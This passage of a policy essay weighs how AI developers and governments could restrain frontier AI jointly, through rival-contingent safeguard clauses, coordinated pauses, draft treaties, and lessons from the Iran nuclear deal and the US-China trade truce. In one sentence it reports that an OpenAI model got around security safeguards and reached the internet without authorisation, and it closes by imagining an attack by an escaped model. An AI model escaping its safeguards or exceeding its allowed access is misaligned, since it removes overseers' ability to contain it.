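OpenAI says it may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk AI system without comparable ones, but only under several conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, and judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it is making the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

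This clause is better drafted than a bare escape clause because the public can see when OpenAI uses it, and a rival's carelessness does not release the company from every obligation. But the minimum it sets can fall when a rival weakens its safeguards, so the least careful developer would again set the level for everyone, with a small margin. If OpenAI's safeguards score 100 on some scale and a rival's score 60, the clause could allow OpenAI to drop to 61. If the rival then drops to 40, OpenAI could drop to 41.

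The test of overall risk ought to prevent this, but it is weaker when several developers apply it separately. Each may reasonably find that its own reduction adds very little risk, even though all the reductions together add a great deal.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, a rival's carelessness can justify looser restrictions, but the defaults differ. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it establishes that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence about where its rivals stand. OpenAI's wording is therefore stricter when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

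### Pausing together

A group of developers could avoid much of the problem if they all stopped at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how they could do this. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the others, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

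The paper describes four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor to test their models and notify the other developers. A law could also require developers to test their models and pause.

Under this scheme, a developer that finds a danger does not fall behind by admitting it, since its competitors stop too. Resuming also depends on safety rather than on a rival's progress. But the incentives to report a failed test are uneven. A developer far behind would be happy to stop everyone else, while the leader has the most to lose from a pause and is the most likely to find a danger first. A shared auditor would help, because the leader could not then keep a failed test to itself.

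Competition law is another obstacle. Regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel, even if the motive is safety. A legal requirement to pause would avoid the problem, and governments could also exempt agreements that meet published conditions.

### The delays of autumn 2026

AI companies have recently delayed training one at a time. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position.

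Anthropic will delay the release of its next AI model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic alone will judge whether its progress is satisfactory, and it has given no measure of progress, so the condition is about as vague as the one for releasing its Mythos-class models.

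Amodei also wants a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. This has some of the features of a good first step. The wait is short, so a rival that ignores it gains little, and Anthropic can stop at any time. It also ends on a fixed date, so nobody has to judge whether a condition has been met. Its weakness is that competitors can't see what Anthropic's researchers do with a new model, though the METR staff working inside the company might be able to confirm that they waited.

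*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay relies on rewards to get rivals to follow. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that the companies then become much more interested in those practices. This requires no agreement or threat, but it works best for practices that companies can copy without giving up much, so it is poorly suited to a long delay.

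Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise gives some reason to doubt that a short delay harms a company as much as companies tend to assume. If complying alone does less harm than developers think, they need fewer guarantees that others will comply before they try it.

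### Two treaties

States can bind each other in ways that companies can't, and can also bind their own companies. A treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China. Each would limit training and dangerous research at home because the other did the same. Since neither trusts the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

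Whether the parties could detect cheating in time depends on how many chips someone can hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 100 chips would reach it in nearly ten months. Monthly checks would therefore give inspectors several chances to catch the smaller cluster before it passed the limit, but perhaps only one to catch the larger. Secret research would be harder to find because it may need only a few people and modest computers.

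The draft sets no end date for the ban, which would last until experts agreed that development could proceed without the dangers the drafters fear. The natural objection is that this is not an exit plan, because a state asked to sign would learn in detail how the restriction begins but very little about how it ends. This is close to the gap that Carlsmith warned about.

Supporters can reply that nobody knows enough to write the test. If researchers have little idea how to make a superintelligence safe, as Bensinger argues, any test drafted today would probably measure the wrong thing, and a bad test that somebody passes is more dangerous than no test. This is a good answer to a demand for technical criteria but a poor one to a demand for a procedure, because the drafters could specify which experts vote, how often, on what question and by what majority without knowing what the evidence will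 look like. They could also let the cap rise in steps, so that the outcome would not depend on a single decision.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2025 review of international agreements on AI safety. Under the treaty, developers training models above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

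The first treaty requires states to stop development now and resume only by agreement, while the second lets them continue under supervision unless the institutes find that they must stop. If the evidence is inconclusive, the ban stays in place under the first treaty, but development probably continues under the second. Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the second, conditional treaty should be easier for sceptics to sign.

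The commitment may be harder to keep, however, because the institutes would be most likely to order a pause when a leading developer had just built something extraordinary, which is when that developer's government would be most tempted to refuse. The British and American institutes have no power to order a pause today. The proposal also needs a rule for ending a pause. If the institutes can stop development whenever they find the risk unacceptable, they could naturally let it resume when they find the risk acceptable, but developers would want to know the standard and the deadline for a decision.

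### The Iran nuclear deal

No AI treaty of either kind exists, but the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme tested many of the same ideas. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to relax sanctions in steps.

| Step | When it was due | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Day | Once inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments, which they did on January 16, 2016 | Most nuclear-related sanctions |
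| Transition Day | October 18, 2023, or earlier if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | Further sanctions, including some on missiles |
| Termination Day | October 18, 2025, unless the UN sanctions had returned | The UN Security Council would close the matter |

Under the second step, Iran would get relief after eight years, or sooner if it let inspectors see enough to rule out secret work. This rewarded openness without letting inspectors postpone relief forever by withholding a conclusion. Inspectors never reached the conclusion that would have brought the date forward. The same design would suit an AI restriction, which the authority would lift on a fixed date, or sooner if the developer passed a demanding set of tests.

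The agreement also contained the best-known example of a snapback. Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran even if it cheated. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief. Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone by making a complaint and vetoing any resolution to keep the relief, even if Russia and China objected.

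The United States was the first party to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran had met its conditions but still lost much of the sanctions relief. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the permitted 3.67 per cent.

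The snapback did not help Iran when the United States left the agreement in 2018, because it protected only the states that had lifted sanctions. Iran could respond only by ceasing to comply itself. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, most of the UN Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the agreement. The European parties kept the sanctions that were due to end in October 2023, citing Iran's violations.

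Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback with a complaint to the UN Security Council on August 28, 2025. They offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides did not reach a deal. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the UN sanctions returned a month after the complaint.

The snapback worked as drafted. It restored the sanctions against the wishes of Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, though they refused to accept that it was valid. It did not bring Iran back into compliance. The sanctions returned three weeks before the right to use the snapback would have expired, and that deadline gave the Europeans a reason to act in 2025 even if they would have preferred to keep the threat in reserve.

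A snapback also reduces the value of the relief it protects. A company deciding whether to build a factory in Iran had to consider that one government's complaint could close the market within weeks. If restrictions have a 20 per cent chance of returning each year, relief lasts five years on average, which is too short for many investments. An AI developer would face a similar problem if officials could withdraw permission to sell a model at any time. Requiring a finding by an independent body before the restriction returns would reduce this risk but slow the response to real cheating.

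The clearest lesson for AI is that each side needs protection in case the other breaks the deal. If China stopped training large models in return for access to American chips, a snapback would let the United States stop selling chips when China cheated. China would need comparable protection in case the United States stopped selling while China was complying. One option is to deliver the chips in small batches as China fulfils each part of its promise, so that neither side ever gives much more than it has received.

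### The American and Chinese truce

The two countries already have a smaller arrangement of this kind. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they hold at least a 50% stake. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. After the two presidents met, both sides suspended these measures for a year. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set November 9, 2026 as the end of the American suspension. American limits from 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China stayed in force.

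Each government suspended its rules without repealing them. If nobody acted, the American rule would "snap back into place" on the set date, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. Unlike Iran's accusers, neither government had to complain of a violation first.

When the year ended, both sides extended the truce by about two months.

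| Suspended measure | First end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| American restrictions on firms owned by blacklisted companies | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese near-ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

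The American dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reported the first Chinese extension, which also covered tariffs, port fees and measures against particular American firms. The two governments published these decisions on the same day, after a video call the previous Friday. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) describes the call.

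The extension was short partly because the United States thought China had kept only some of its commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on buying $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained about rare earth deliveries, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). A two-month extension was a moderate response, since ending the truce would have punished both sides and extending it for another full year would have removed the pressure on China to catch up.

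Short terms also make it easier to keep a promise. Suppose a government weights next year at only 0.3 compared with this year. In the earlier game, it would cheat on a promise renewed yearly. It weights the next two months at about 0.82 compared with the current two, so it would keep a promise renewed every two months if the other side could detect cheating within that time. Shorter terms don't help if cheating takes a year to discover.

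Temporary suspensions are much less useful to businesses. A company that needs gallium can't plan a factory around a permission that lasts until January 27. That date gives China a small advantage because its near-ban returns 17 days after the American suspension ends, so China can see what the United States does before deciding whether to extend its own suspension again.

The truce was also a test of what happens when one side tightens restrictions the bargain doesn't cover. In mid-November, days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the remote use of advanced AI chips. It requires licences to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that data centre operators also need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. *BIS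 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop people evading existing limits through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction".

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the November 19 summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Yet China did not retaliate by letting its near-ban on gallium return. On November 24, it announced that it would extend its suspension of the near-ban to late January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). China may have judged that the truce helped it more than the new rule hurt it, or it may be waiting until January to respond. In either case, the written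 exchange of suspensions survived a dispute over an issue it did not cover, which the two sides had not managed in the autumn of 2025.

Neither side has published a condition for making the relaxation permanent. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on China's economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Ganglani that the main question was what conditions would have to be met to extend the truce beyond January. After more than a year, a company affected by the American rule still can't tell whether its future depends on soybeans, rare earths or something else. None of the purchases would make it safer to let a blacklisted firm's subsidiary buy American technology, so the relaxation depends on the state of the bargain rather than the danger that was supposed to justify the rule.

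On AI, the two governments have agreed to much less. In September they set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither step restricts anything, but the channel would let a government that detects an attack by an escaped Chinese or American model ask whether it was an accident before retaliating. Any later agreement to hold back AI development would need such a channel to survive a false alarm.
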